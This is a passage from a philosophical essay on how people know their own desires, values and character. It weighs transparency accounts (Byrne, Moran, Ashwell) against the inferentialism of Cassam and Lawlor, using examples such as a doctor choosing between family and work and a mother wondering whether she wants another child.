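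This account does not require people to be reasonable. Fernández discusses a man whose racist beliefs come from his emotions. Those emotions can justify his belief that he holds racist views, even though they do not justify the views themselves. The reviewer is less sure about urges. Someone hooked on a television series finds it unpleasant to miss an episode *because* she wants to watch it. If she learns about her desire from that unpleasantness, she is learning about it from an effect, but Fernández's account requires her to learn about it from a cause. Ana's low spirits in the car park could also be an effect of wanting to be at home.

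Moran also connects knowledge of an attitude with the reasons for it, but he thinks a person who asks "Do I want X?" should ordinarily treat it as the question "Is X worth wanting?" and answer by making up her mind. She doesn't infer from her answer that she has the desire. Moran also treats the link between the two questions as a standard that people ought to meet but sometimes don't. Someone who can't help being afraid may admit that there is nothing to fear, but she can't dismiss the question of whether there is.

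The three accounts explain the cyclist's case differently. On Byrne's account, the case is an exception to a useful rule, and the cyclist knows that he doesn't want to go out. On Fernández's account, something that normally causes the desire to cycle may be present without producing it, so he could have some justification for believing that he wants to cycle and still be wrong. For Moran, something has gone wrong in the cyclist himself, because his thinking about what is desirable doesn't change his desires.

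That may be right about the cyclist, but it doesn't explain how he knows that he has no desire to go. Ashwell makes this objection to Moran and a related one about unwanted desires. Suppose someone wants to watch more television although she sees no value in it. Moran would say that she is estranged from this desire. But she feels guilty about it, which suggests she regards it as her own, and she seems to know about it without studying her behaviour. If she can know this desire without asking what is valuable, Ashwell asks why we shouldn't suppose she knows all her desires that way.

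### From desiring to valuing

There are two ways to extend the method to values. "Do I value X?" could become "Is X valuable?", a question about X's worth in general, or "Is X to be valued by me?", a question about whether a particular person should care about X, given her life and circumstances.

Asking "Is X valuable?" would lead people to attribute far too many values to themselves. By analogy with Byrne's rule for desire, Ana would have to believe that she values anything she finds valuable. But she thinks well of cello playing, Arctic exploration and the contemplative life without caring about any of them. Frankfurt and Kubala describe this gap between recognising the worth of things and having room for them in one's life. Ashwell, using herself as an example, judges that it would be valuable to have children and raise them in a loving home, but she finds no desire in herself to do so.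 Byrne's exception does not apply, because the life she intends to have without children isn't undesirable.

The same question works poorly when Ana wants to rank her values. By following Byrne's rule, she may learn that she wants to be at home and also wants to be on the ward, but wanting something is not the same as preferring it to everything else, and Byrne leaves knowledge of preferences aside. Comparing the worth of the two would not help her either. Ana presumably believes that her neighbour's children matter just as much as her own. If she inferred how much she cares from her judgments of worth, she would have to conclude that she cares about both sets of children equally. She might also decide that she does more good in a morning at the hospital than in a week of bedtime stories, and still put her family first.

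People also want things they do not judge to be valuable. In a talk, *Knowing Our Desires*, Ashwell calls this "valuing-free desiring" and gives the example of wanting another drink while believing it would be a bad idea. Similarly, people can value something they do not judge to be valuable, as Rafael does with football. If he asks whether following it is worthwhile, he will answer no and conclude that he doesn't value it, although he plainly cares who wins.

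One could weaken "valuable" to mean only that there is something to be said for a thing. The drink and the football would then count as valuable, but so would many more things that people don't care about. Ashwell observes that burning treasured family photographs would keep her warm on a winter's night, so there is something to be said for it, but she has no desire to do it.

"Is X to be valued by me?" is a better question. It lets Ana consider that these children are hers, that they depend on her, and that she has spent years training as a doctor. Her neighbour's children and the cello are no longer counterexamples. On Moran's reading, it is also the right question for her, because she would be deciding what to care about from now on. If she decides to put her family first, and her concern follows her decision, she will know what her priority is.

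But the question is now about Ana as well as the world. Whether she should devote herself to medicine depends partly on whether it absorbs her and whether she would be miserable without it. Conlan, Merlo and Wright call a rule "illicitly demanding" if a person can apply it only when she already has self-knowledge that the rule doesn't explain. They raise this objection against Byrne's treatment of belief and intention, and it seems at least as serious here. If Ana has to know how much she cares about medicine before she can work out whether to value it, she learns nothing new from the method.

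A defender of the method could reply that Ana only needs to care about medicine, not to know that she does. Because she cares, her patients' needs strike her as important, and she can think about those needs without thinking about herself. This fits Frankfurt's view that people find things important in light of what they already care about. But it also changes what the method does, because Ana would be learning what she values from its effects on how the world looks to her, and her reasons would not be determining her values in the way Moran describes.

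Fernández's account has the same problem. It treats valuing something as a ground for desiring it, so it can explain how Ana, if she values her family, knows she wants to be at home. To explain how she knows that she values her family, it would have to identify the normal causes of valuing. A conviction that her children need her might be one. But Martin, the executive in Helm's story, now has the same conviction, and he could justifiably but wrongly infer from it that he values time with his children.

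### How valuable things look

Ashwell suggests that defenders of transparency should replace judgments of value with appearances of value. A person can believe there is a tree behind a fence because someone told her so, although she can't see it. Similarly, she may believe her dentist that flossing is worthwhile, although it doesn't look at all attractive to her. Appearances can also persist when we judge otherwise. The two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and another glass of wine can look good to someone who knows she should stop. Ashwell proposes that we know what we want from how desirable things look to us, whatever we judge about them.

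The proposal fits the hard cases well. Martin believes that time with his children is valuable, but an afternoon with them still looks like a chore to him. To Rafael, the next match looks well worth watching. Martin's attention stays on his children and Rafael's on the match, so the method is still transparent in that respect.

Ashwell acknowledges that the new version has a drawback. One attraction of transparency was that people could know their own minds using only abilities they need anyway for knowing about the world. The new version needs a capacity for seeing things as valuable, and probably a causal connection from our desires to the way things look.

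In her talk, Ashwell goes further and doubts that appearances are enough to tell us even what we desire. They seem to match what a person likes more closely than what she is motivated to get, and research on motivation suggests that liking and wanting may depend on different systems in the brain. Studies of young children raise another problem. At about two and a half, children recognise that people want different things, before they typically recognise that people have different beliefs. If we learned our desires by noticing which things looked desirable, we might expect small children to assume that everybody wants what they want. Ashwell concludes that to know what we want we must "keep one eye on ourselves", because we have to notice an inner push or pull.

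Valuing adds a further difficulty because it lasts, while appearances come and go. After a night shift, breakfast with the children may look to Ana like one more job. A beloved hobby can lose its appeal for a month. To find out what she values, she would need to keep track of how things look to her over many weeks and in different moods, which means collecting evidence about herself.

### Does the method need perfectly rational people?

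Whatever question Ana asks about the world, she needs a way to get from her answer to a conclusion about herself. Cassam argues that one popular version of the method relies on a connection that does not hold for human beings. He takes this version from the philosopher David Finkelstein, who replaced Evans's question about truth with a question about what one ought rationally to believe. This makes the method easy to extend, since a person can also ask what she ought rationally to want, fear or value. But Cassam says she can discover her actual attitudes this way only if they are what they rationally ought to be.

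Cassam calls a creature that meets this standard *homo philosophicus*. It believes, wants and fears exactly what it rationally should, and knows or justifiably believes that it does. Cassam (2015) contrasts it with *homo sapiens*, which can reason carelessly and have irrational desires. His evidence includes psychological research on biased and hasty thinking. In a draft chapter, *Psychological Rationalism*, he calls our differences from *homo philosophicus* "the Disparity" and argues that these differences are extensive enough to make the method unreliable.

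A defender of the method might answer with one of Cassam's own examples. Oliver believes that government agents planted explosives in the World Trade Center. He is gullible and prone to conspiracy theories, so this is not what he rationally ought to believe. But as Lynch points out in *Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam* (2016), Oliver can go over what he takes to be the evidence, conclude that the government was involved, and correctly report that he believes it. His poor reasoning affects both his belief and his review of the evidence, so the two still agree.

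Schwenkler uses this to defend Moran in *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits*, arguing that Moran never assumed that people's attitudes are generally reasonable. At most he assumed that many of them match what the person *takes* the balance of reasons to be. Bad reasons don't undermine his view as long as the person mistakes them for good ones. According to Roche's review of *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, Byrne's version is even less vulnerable to Cassam's argument because it doesn't mention rationality. It needs only a reliable match between what people desire and what they judge desirable, and the two could match even if both were foolish.

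Lynch explains that Cassam had anticipated this reply and answers that even this weaker match often fails outside belief, since a person may want another martini while thinking that he shouldn't. Cassam argues that it can fail for belief too, using Christopher Peacocke's example of a professor who judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but whose hiring decisions suggest that she doesn't really believe it. Lynch suspects that this is a borderline case, since the professor does at least think that the degrees are equal whenever the question comes up. Schwenkler's reply therefore succeeds for belief, because mismatches are unusual enough for the method to be a good guide.

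Values are different, because the reply works only if people care about what they judge to be valuable. Schwenkler is right that Ana could have silly reasons for thinking that she should put her family first, and that this alone wouldn't stop her from knowing her priority. But Martin's judgments don't match what he cares about. Schwenkler grants that much substantial self-knowledge has this problem. For example, a woman may judge on reflection that her career is satisfying and remain dissatisfied with it. He adds that Moran discussed such cases at length. This answers the charge that Moran was naive, but people like Martin still can't learn their values by thinking about reasons.

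A stronger link between judgment and motivation would help. The paper *Judgment Internalism* argues that the two are necessarily connected, because this best explains how the transparency method can tell us what we desire. But the argument depends on the method being reliable for desires, and Ashwell's examples suggest that it is not always reliable. Even if Martin's judgment did give him some motivation to play with his children, valuing also involves feelings. He could be motivated to go to the school play and still be bored throughout.

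Mark holds that the method reveals beliefs only as commitments, not as dispositions. Something similar seems true of values, which would explain why Ana's Sunday conclusion gave her so little information about how she would feel the following Saturday.

Cassam's argument doesn't go far enough, because human irrationality is only part of the explanation. Even if Ana were *homo philosophicus*, with every attitude exactly as it should be, she would recognise the worth of many more things than she could care about, and that wouldn't be irrational. Someone who sees that the evidence for a claim is conclusive ought to believe it, but someone who sees that medicine is worth a lifetime's devotion may devote herself to it or not. If Ana's reasons permit her to put either her family or her work first, then even a perfectly rational Ana couldn't work out from those reasons which of them she does put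 first.

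## Inferring what you want from inner evidence

When Ana's reasons don't settle which she puts first, she has other evidence, such as her low spirits in the car park and the breakfasts she pictures on the ward. In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) argues that people routinely learn what they want by working out what causes feelings and imaginings like these. Her theory is about desires rather than values.

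### Katherine's question

Lawlor's main example is Katherine, a young mother who is watching her son sleep in his crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her, and she can't tell whether they are an instruction from some part of her or the answer to a question she has been considering without quite noticing. They don't feel decisive enough to be an answer, so she takes them as a sign that it is time to think properly about having another child.

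Katherine begins to notice what passes through her mind. As she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance reveals that she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. Lawlor calls these experiences "internal promptings", a term Cassam took from her.

These promptings may be enough for Katherine to say "I want another child" and feel at ease with it. Lawlor thinks they probably won't be, because Katherine has felt wistful about her son's growing up for months and learns little from a few more wistful moments. So she tries saying "I think I want another" and watches how she reacts. She may find herself resisting it, thinking, "No, that's not it." She may also give up and say that she doesn't know, or that she both wants a child and doesn't. Lawlor observes that people seldom stay in either position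 for long. Someone who is ambivalent soon has to say which she wants more. If Katherine never reaches an answer, she will eventually feel pressure to give herself a desire that fits her inaction, such as "I wanted it, but not enough."

If she still thinks there is an answer, she can prompt her imagination on purpose, by replaying the scenes and filling them out. She may then notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, frozen in time, and conclude that she really wants "to have him all over again". The earlier promptings fitted this desire and the desire for a second child equally well, so she could easily have been wrong if she had stopped at the baby clothes.

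### From promptings to their cause

Lawlor calls this method causal self-interpretation. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Katherine notices certain memories, images and inner words, and her emotional reactions to them.
2. She asks what is causing them: "Why do I keep coming back to that?"
3. She judges that a desire for another child would explain them better than anything else she can think of.
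4. She concludes, provisionally, that she has this desire.
5. She tries out the conclusion, in imagination and in what she does, and sees whether it holds up.

Philosophers call the third step an inference to the best explanation, the same kind of inference doctors make from symptoms to an illness. Katherine is asking where her thoughts come from, not whether they are reasonable. She also has to explain them together. If she couldn't believe that she envied her acquaintance, or that she feared a second pregnancy might not work out, she would have less reason to believe that she wanted another child.

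Katherine has no certain sign that she is right. Some people find uncertainty so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they reach, so being able to live with an answer proves little. People also live with an answer to test it, as Katherine might by keeping the baby clothes instead of giving them to charity. Still, Lawlor describes two typical signs of success. One is that the desire explains why these images have taken up so much of Katherine's mind. The other is that her imaginings change once she has named the desire. She begins to feel hope or anticipation, and asks "how might we?" instead of "do I want this?"

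Lawlor suggests that a passing image could reveal a desire because desires compete for a person's limited attention, though Lawlor admits that this is speculation. A desire that causes vivid, absorbing images is more likely to get attention, and so more likely to affect what the person decides to do. The images could then inform Katherine about her desire without any part of her intending them to. The philosopher Colin McGinn, by contrast, writes as if the unconscious threw images into consciousness with a motive, which would require some part of her to know already what it was trying to tell her. Lawlor leaves open whether such images are effects of a desire or part of what it is to have one.

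### What to want and what one wants

Like Ana, Katherine has to both decide what to aim for and find out what she already wants. Lawlor thinks people confuse these questions because they often ask what they want only when they have a decision to make. But Katherine can set aside money, her career and other people's expectations and still ask, "Do I really want this?" She might find she does want a second child and still decide against having one. Or she might try for years to have a second child and then realise she never wanted one.

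Lawlor describes knowledge of what one wants as a cognitive accomplishment, meaning that a person gets it by discovering a desire that was there anyway. She contrasts this account with three others.

- **Self-constitution.** The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor holds that people partly shape their emotions, and the desires bound up with them, by interpreting them. Katherine's coming to see herself as longing for a child would help to make it true that she longs for one. Taylor adds that people can't change their feelings just by renaming them, since the new description has to feel right.
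- **Rational supervenience.** Sydney Shoemaker, an American philosopher, holds that a rational person who has a desire, and understands what desires are, thereby knows that she has it. If she would say yes to "Shall I give you X?", she will also say yes to "Do you want X?"
- **Rational self-constitution.** This is Lawlor's name for Moran's view that a person ordinarily knows what she wants by making up her mind about what is worth wanting.

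Lawlor argues against Shoemaker by imagining someone asking Katherine, "Shall I give you another child?" Katherine could be perfectly rational and still not know what to say. To answer, she would have to attend to the images and feelings the question stirred up and infer what she wants from them, but Shoemaker's account was supposed to make such inference unnecessary. Lawlor also argues that Moran has explained how people know what to want, which is different from knowing what they do want.

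Lawlor also appeals to what the search is like. Katherine feels that there is a fact about what she wants and that finding it matters. That feeling is weak evidence, because a person may have it before she has formed any desire. Katherine's discovery that she wants her son "all over again" is stronger evidence. If interpreting herself as wanting a second child were enough to make her want one, it would be hard to see how her own fantasies could show that the interpretation was wrong.

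### Cassam's general theory

Lawlor claims only that inference from promptings is one common route to knowing one's desires. She mentions others, such as hearing unexpected news and being keenly disappointed. Cassam defends a much broader inferentialism in *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a draft chapter of *Self-Knowledge for Humans*. He argues that people know their beliefs, desires, hopes and fears primarily by inference. He is concerned with "standing" attitudes, which people keep even while asleep.

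On this theory, a person who knows that she has an attitude normally has access to evidence of it, understands at least implicitly what the evidence indicates, and infers from it that she has the attitude. The inference may be quick and unconscious. In *What Do You Really Want?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Cassam uses an example from Proust to illustrate the need for understanding. Marcel assumes that he no longer loves Albertine, until he hears that she has gone and feels anguish. To learn from the anguish that he loves her, he needs some idea of what anguish at a person's departure signifies.

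The theory allows for many kinds of evidence, including behaviour. It even covers the transparency method, because Cassam thinks that anyone who moves from "I ought to want this" to "I want this" relies on an assumption about how her mind works.

One of Cassam's arguments for inference proceeds by elimination. He borrows the philosopher Paul Boghossian's idea that knowledge of our attitudes must rest on inference, inner observation or nothing. Cassam rejects inner observation. He also denies that such knowledge could rest on nothing, because people can be wrong about their attitudes and some are better than others at reporting their inner states. Agentialists will reply that he has left out people's knowledge of what they themselves make. Cassam answers with the example of a worker in a souvenir factory who makes models of Buckingham Palace with 27 windows each. She may know without looking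 how many windows a model has, but only because she knows the design and knows that her models usually come out as planned. His answer seems right, and it resembles Gertler's explanation of how the deliberative juror knows that she has dropped her belief.

Cassam also cites an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Sixty students did long, repetitive tasks, and the experimenters then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell a waiting student that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as significantly more enjoyable than those who got $20, whose ratings were close to those of students who had only done the tasks. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that the students who got $1 inferred that they had enjoyed the tasks because, unlike those who got $20, they couldn't attribute what they had said to the money.

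Cassam acknowledges that Bem's theory is controversial among psychologists. Even if Bem was right, the experiment would show only that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, and Cassam also needs such inferences to give them knowledge of those attitudes. The students paid $1 had done the same dull tasks as everyone else, so their inference probably gave them either a false belief about how much they had enjoyed the tasks or a new opinion of them, rather than knowledge of an attitude they already had.

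### Knowing without seeming to infer

Most people who order a gin and tonic just know that they want one, and don't feel that they have inferred it. Many philosophers treat this as the normal case. Donald Davidson wrote that he seldom needs evidence to find out what he believes, and Boghossian holds that inference is neither required nor relevant.

In *What Asymmetry?*, Cassam (2015) replies that knowledge can be "inferential" in two senses. It is psychologically inferential if the person reached it by an inference, and epistemologically inferential if their justification comes partly from their justification for believing something else. How things seem to the drinker can't show where her justification comes from, and if people make some inferences without noticing, it can't show whether she made one either. Perhaps she pictured the drink, remembered enjoying one last night and drew her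 conclusion in an instant. Cassam adds that "I'd like a gin and tonic" is mainly a way of ordering, so it may not express any self-knowledge.

Lawlor suggests why an inference might go unnoticed. A woman who says she "just knows" that she wants to go for a run may have inferred this from stirrings in her legs and images of a path. Once she has attributed the desire to herself, those images seem so much a part of it that she no longer thinks of them as evidence.

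Lynch objects in *Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam* that positing unconscious inferences is ad hoc unless there is independent evidence for them. He asks what fact a man could be relying on when he infers that he believes he is wearing socks. Cassam has no good answer, and examples like Katherine's don't supply one. It is also not obvious that we always need evidence about ourselves to know what we want. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, starts from a hungry diner who studies a menu to find out what he wants, and the diner seems to be attending to the food.

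Lynch's objection is much less damaging to Lawlor, who grants that a thirsty person may simply know that she wants something cool to drink. In *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans*, Gertler points out that Lawlor presents her account as a counterexample to certain claims about self-knowledge, not as a general theory. It works as a counterexample because Katherine is not ill or deeply repressed, and it is hard to describe what she does as anything other than weighing evidence.

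Cassam thinks Katherine can infer her desire and still have an advantage over other people, because her evidence differs from theirs even though her way of knowing doesn't. In his example, Katherine's best friend, Melissa, is also curious about whether Katherine wants another child. Melissa has to go by what Katherine says and does, while Katherine can go by what she feels and imagines. Katherine could narrow this difference by telling Melissa what has been going through her mind, though Melissa would still be relying on Katherine's word.

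### Knowing the promptings

Boghossian also objects that if people could know their beliefs only by inferring them from other beliefs they knew they had, they would need to have inferred those as well, and so on without end. Cassam replies that the inference can start from something other than a belief, such as the images and feelings Katherine starts from.

But Katherine also has to know about the images and feelings. Cassam takes this up in *Knowing Your Evidence*, the next chapter in draft. Someone can infer from droppings that a pig is nearby only if she knows that the droppings are there and what they indicate. Similarly, Katherine needs to know that she is feeling a yearning, and for what. An inferentialist could say that she notices her promptings and then infers her desire from them, which would stop the regress. Cassam thinks this underestimates how much she has to interpret. If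 she says to herself "I want another one" while folding clothes, the words alone don't determine what she wants another of. She understands them because she knows what she has been thinking about. Cassam believes that she identifies her yearning in much the same way. He draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that people nearly always know their own thoughts by interpretation.

Lynch doubts that people need to consult the context to tell what they are yearning for. If Katherine had a sudden yearning for tea while thinking about having another child, she would hardly mistake it for a yearning for a baby. And if her husband had been pressing her to have another child, the context would fit both a yearning for a child and a yearning for him to stop, yet she might have no trouble telling which she felt.

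Both of them seem to be right about some promptings. The yearning for tea needs no interpretation, but Lawlor wrote that Katherine's emotion on hearing of the pregnancy "could be envy". Katherine would have to think about what else was going on in her life to decide whether it was. That means relying on other things she knows about her own mind, so Cassam faces a charge of circularity. He accepts that there is a circle and compares it to solving simultaneous equations, in which each value depends on the others. The circle would be vicious only if Katherine had to know that she yearned for a child before she could find out that she did.

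That answers the circularity objection, but interpretations can support one another and still be mistaken. If Katherine has already half decided that she wants a child, she is more likely to call the feeling envy, and then to count the envy as evidence that she wants one.

### Whether the sense of ease is evidence

If Katherine feels at ease when she says "I want another child", Cassam treats that as evidence that she does want one. He compares her to a diner who orders a glass of champagne and realises, as soon as he has spoken, that he wants a vodka martini. The diner may have changed his mind, but Cassam thinks the reaction may instead reveal what the diner wanted all along.

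Katherine's ease could have other causes. She has been uncertain for a long time, and any answer might come as a relief. Searching for the desire might also create it. Lawlor notes Bernard Williams's claim that imaginative reflection can add or remove motivations. After weeks of picturing a newborn, Katherine might want a child even if she did not want one when she began.

The change in her imaginings doesn't help much to show whether she discovered an old desire or formed a new one, because hope and practical planning would follow in either case. The promptings she had before she started looking are more helpful, because a desire that began this week can't have caused the images she had last month. The best evidence that she discovered the desire is therefore that it explains those earlier promptings better than the alternatives do.

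Some experimental evidence supports using imagination in this way. Gertler cites 1999 studies by Schultheiss and Brunstein which suggest that people can detect motives they were unaware of by vividly imagining a future situation and attending to how it would make them feel. But the studies concerned playing a competitive video game, and as Gertler says, people are probably less emotionally invested in that than in having a child.

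### Desires held at arm's length

Moran's main objection to inferentialism is that someone who knows an attitude only from evidence may be unable to speak for it. Lawlor replies that Moran asks for too much. Knowing that she wants a child may bring Katherine new responsibilities, but she doesn't have to endorse the desire in order to know about it.

Sometimes people most need to know about the attitudes they can't endorse. *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes* (Lawlor 2008) describes a woman named Cora who has every reason to think that blue-eyed people are as intelligent as anyone else. But she reacts badly to them and tends to treat them as inferior. If Cora consulted only her reasons, she would credit herself with a belief in equality that she doesn't have. She has to look at her reactions to discover her prejudice, and she can't try to get rid of it until she does.

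Cassam replies that inferring a desire doesn't make it alien. Katherine's desire may feel even more like her own because it runs through her dreams and fantasies. He then imagines a different Katherine, who has no children and has never wanted any. She worries that she will regret this, persuades herself that she ought to have a child, and perhaps comes to want one. She could give excellent reasons for this desire, yet it might feel alien to her because it came only from reasons.

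Lynch (2021), in *Being self-deceived about one's own mental state*, thinks that Cassam has missed part of Moran's point. A person can infer what her neighbour believes and happen to agree with him, but evidence that he believes it gives her no reason to think it true. If people knew their own attitudes in this way, they too would endorse them only by accident. Lynch replies that when Katherine lingers over the memory of a newborn in her arms, she is attending to what having another child would be like, and it appeals to her. She therefore becomes aware of a reason to want another child at the same moment as she gains evidence that she wants one. This is a better reply than Cassam's, although it doesn't cover every prompting. As Lynch points out, someone who overhears her own inner speech need not be thinking about its subject. The words "have another" do not, by themselves, make Katherine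 aware of anything good about having another child.

Lynch also rejects Lawlor's idea that people infer desires as the hidden causes of their feelings, because it would leave them without direct awareness of those desires. He compares Katherine to someone who sees a dog's tail sticking out from behind a wall and infers that a dog is there. The tail is part of the dog, not an effect of it. Likewise, Katherine's longing would be part of wanting a child, so she would be directly aware of her desire even though she had to infer the rest of it.

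This makes the desire seem less remote, but it doesn't make the inference any more reliable, because the same feeling can be part of different attitudes. Lynch's own example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who feels delight whenever she meets Vronsky but sincerely believes that his attentions displease her. She realises her mistake only when she goes to a party expecting to see him and is disappointed that he isn't there.

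## Inferring your values and character

Cassam thinks Ana can learn about a priority that may have guided her for years, much as Katherine could learn about a single desire. *Knowing Yourself*, a draft chapter of his 2014 book, argues that people learn about their values, emotions and character by inference, mostly from inner evidence.

### Trivial and substantial self-knowledge

A person who knows that she believes she is wearing socks has what Cassam calls trivial self-knowledge. He lists ten marks of substantial self-knowledge instead of defining it, and the more of them a piece of self-knowledge has, the more substantial he takes it to be. A person can be mistaken about it, and other people can challenge and correct her. She gets it indirectly, from evidence and with some effort, and she can't usually get it by the transparency method. Repression, self-deception, bias or embarrassment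 may keep her from it, often because the truth doesn't fit her picture of herself. Having it matters practically or morally.

If Ana came to know that she puts her work ahead of her family, her knowledge would have all ten marks. Her partner could dispute that conclusion, and she might have resisted it for years because she thinks of herself as a devoted mother. Once she accepted it, she might change her hours, or at least stop blaming the hospital for them.

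Knowledge of the same kind of attitude can be trivial or substantial. As Lynch notes in *Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam*, wanting vanilla ice cream rather than chocolate and wanting another child are both desires, but usually only the first is trivial to know. Cassam also doubts that a parent normally needs any effort to know that she loves her child. Ana can probably take it for granted that she loves her children, but she can't assume that they matter more to her than the ward.

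Cassam thinks philosophers have neglected substantial self-knowledge because they study self-knowledge for how unlike other knowledge it seems, and they assume there is nothing unusual about how people know their own characters. On his view, they take for granted the behaviourism he rejects, which says that people learn what they are like by observing what they say and do.

### From dismay to fastidiousness

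Some philosophers doubt that people have characters to know about. Gilbert Harman defines character traits as stable, long-term dispositions to act in distinctive ways, and argues that people's situations explain their behaviour better than such traits do. One source of evidence is Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which participants were told to give increasingly strong electric shocks to an unseen "victim" who answered questions wrongly. All of them went to at least 300 volts, and 65% went to the maximum of 450. It is hard to believe that a shared defect of character explains this.

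Cassam accepts that character may explain little in circumstances as extreme as these, but he thinks it explains a good deal elsewhere. He imagines a man named Woody who keeps his desk tidy, folds his clothes carefully at bedtime and spends a lot of time at work filing and labelling documents. Woody also nags his teenage children about their bedrooms, even though they are tidy by teenage standards. Fastidiousness explains all of this behaviour, whereas fear of his boss might explain the filing but not the folded clothes or the nagging.

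This answer depends on the behaviour recurring in different settings. Ana's extra shifts are all at one hospital, where the pressure to volunteer might lead most doctors to do the same, so they are weaker evidence of her character than Woody's habits are of his.

Cassam also rejects Harman's definition. Someone could file and fold as carefully as Woody for different reasons. A fastidious person acts this way because mess bothers him and he cares about order. So to know that he is fastidious, Woody has to know what he cares about, and Cassam thinks it would be strange if Woody could learn this only by watching himself tidy.

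Instead, Woody can attend to his thoughts and feelings. He feels dismay and irritation when he pictures his children's bedrooms, and again when he remembers that he left work without tidying his desk, which he wants to put right as soon as possible. When he thinks about tomorrow, he dwells on the order he will have to restore. When he compares himself with his less meticulous colleagues, he thinks that if you want something done right, you should do it yourself. He infers from these thoughts and feelings that he cares about tidiness and attention to detail. Cassam draws here on Frankfurt's idea that people who care about something are vulnerable to its loss.

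Woody doesn't yet know that he is fastidious. He may lack the concept, or it may never have occurred to him to apply it to himself. If it does occur to him, he may wonder whether he cares about tidiness *enough* to count as fastidious, or whether he has obsessive compulsive disorder. He needs a second inference, from what he cares about to what kind of person he is. Feeling more dismay won't help him much with that inference, because he also has to know what fastidiousness is and where it shades into illness. Similarly, Ana could know exactly how she feels about the ward and still not know whether to call herself dedicated or a workaholic.

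Gertler points out that the example seems to involve three inferences rather than two. Cassam believes that people have to interpret their own feelings, so Woody must first infer that he feels dismay at the mess. He could be wrong about this too, for example if he is really annoyed with his children about something else.

Gertler raises a more serious problem. Psychological research suggests that people can't reliably discover their deep-seated traits, which are largely unconscious, by consciously reflecting on their attitudes and motives. They often understand these traits better if they ignore their inner evidence and consider their past behaviour, or even information about their peers. Their spouses and close friends are typically better than they are at predicting actions that come from unconscious tendencies.

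Cassam can accept these findings, since he allows that behaviour is part of the evidence. But he says that Woody's evidence is not mainly behavioural, and the findings suggest that for some traits the evidence should be. Behaviourists are wrong about what fastidiousness is, because a person who merely acts tidily may not be fastidious. Looking at how he behaves may still be a good way for someone to find out whether he is.

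### Why behaviour is poor evidence of values

Cassam's case against behaviourism is stronger for values. He borrows Charles Taylor's example of an instinctive racist, who feels moral solidarity only with people of his own race. This man may sincerely say that he knows race shouldn't make any difference, but he doesn't feel it. He may also treat everyone impeccably. Lawlor's Cora could have discovered her prejudice by noticing how she treated blue-eyed people, but the instinctive racist would find nothing wrong in his conduct. He would have to notice how he thinks and feels, for example that news of a disaster upsets him only when the victims look like him.

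Even if he treats people fairly, his feelings matter because he was asking what he values, though they may matter less to the people he deals with. If valuing equality usually includes caring about it, he has judged it valuable without fully valuing it. His conduct is still important evidence. In an earlier chapter, Cassam stressed that people must act on racial equality as well as espouse it. Conduct can therefore show that someone lacks a value he professes, but not that he has it.

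Even bad conduct can be hard to interpret. Cassam quotes a biographer who describes Friedrich Engels, the co-author of *The Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, as a "raffish, high-living, heavy-drinking devotee of the good things in life". Engels didn't live as people might expect a socialist to, but it would be hard to argue that he wasn't one.

A behaviourist could reply that writing the *Manifesto* was also behaviour, and excellent evidence of Engels's values. That is fair, and it means the example counts only against judging people's values by their lifestyle, not against all behavioural evidence. But Engels's writings are good evidence only if he meant them, and his drinking is evidence against his socialism only if he thought socialists should give up such pleasures. Observers have to form some view of what he thought and cared about before they can infer his values from his behaviour.

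Tony Benn's question, "Am I a socialist?", presents a different difficulty, because we have a much less clear idea of socialist behaviour than of racist behaviour. Benn also couldn't answer it just by checking whether he believed a list of socialist doctrines. Cassam thinks being a socialist in the relevant sense involves having certain concerns and thinking in a certain way, which includes tending to explain historical and political events along socialist lines. Benn would have to look for patterns in what he wanted and how he thought, and he would need to know which patterns were relevant. Anger at a rich landlord, for instance, might come from a concern for equality or from envy.

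Ana's problem is like Benn's in this respect. Doctors who put their families first don't all behave the same way. One might refuse every extra shift, and another might take them all to pay for a child's treatment. To know what her shifts reveal about her, Ana has to know what she was thinking when she agreed to them and how she felt when the hospital asked somebody else.

### Marcel's anguish

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, has argued that this kind of self-examination is the wrong way to learn about love. Her example is Proust's Marcel, who analysed himself with great care before he heard that Albertine had gone. He compared the mediocre pleasures she gave him with the rich ones she prevented him from having, and concluded that he no longer loved her.

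Nussbaum blames Marcel's mistake on "intellectualism", the view that people can best find out whether they love someone by studying themselves with scientific detachment. In her reading of Proust, Marcel's anguish is itself knowledge of his love, rather than evidence from which he infers it. She compares it to what the Stoics called a cataleptic impression, which guarantees its own truth and compels assent. She also holds that his suffering constitutes his love, so that while he was denying that he loved Albertine, he didn't love her.

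Cassam replies that Marcel's anguish could have had another cause. People also feel anguish when they lose someone they depend on but don't love, and they may mistake one for the other. Marcel therefore has to interpret what he feels, even if he does so instantly. Cassam also argues that love doesn't disappear when a person denies it, since people can be jealous or depressed while insisting that they are not.

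Both replies are convincing, but Nussbaum is right that Marcel's anguish seems more closely connected to his love than a footprint is to the person who left it. Lynch can explain this by treating the anguish as part of Marcel's love, just as Katherine's longing may be part of her desire. This explanation doesn't require the anguish to be infallible.

The example also shows a limit of Cassam's method. Marcel inferred both his first conclusion and his second from evidence about himself. He got the first one wrong because he didn't consider how he would feel if Albertine left, and he had no good evidence about that until she did. If Ana has never had to give up either her work or her time with her family, she may lack the most useful evidence about which matters more to her.

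Cassam says that people infer their values and emotions with the help of a "theory". A simpler version of the complaint that he makes self-knowledge too intellectual is that ordinary people know plenty about themselves without having any theories. Cassam first answers that the theory can be modest and unspoken. Nobody can believe that she is generous without some idea of what generosity is, even if she couldn't put it into words.

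Cassam's next reply is less conciliatory, and says that substantial self-knowledge really is an intellectual achievement, which some people have more of because they understand more. A man who doesn't know what fastidiousness is can't know that he is fastidious. Cassam adds that cleverness doesn't prevent repression or self-deception. Marcel's case suggests that cleverness can even make things worse, because his skill at analysing himself made him confident in the wrong answer.

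### Remorse and recognition

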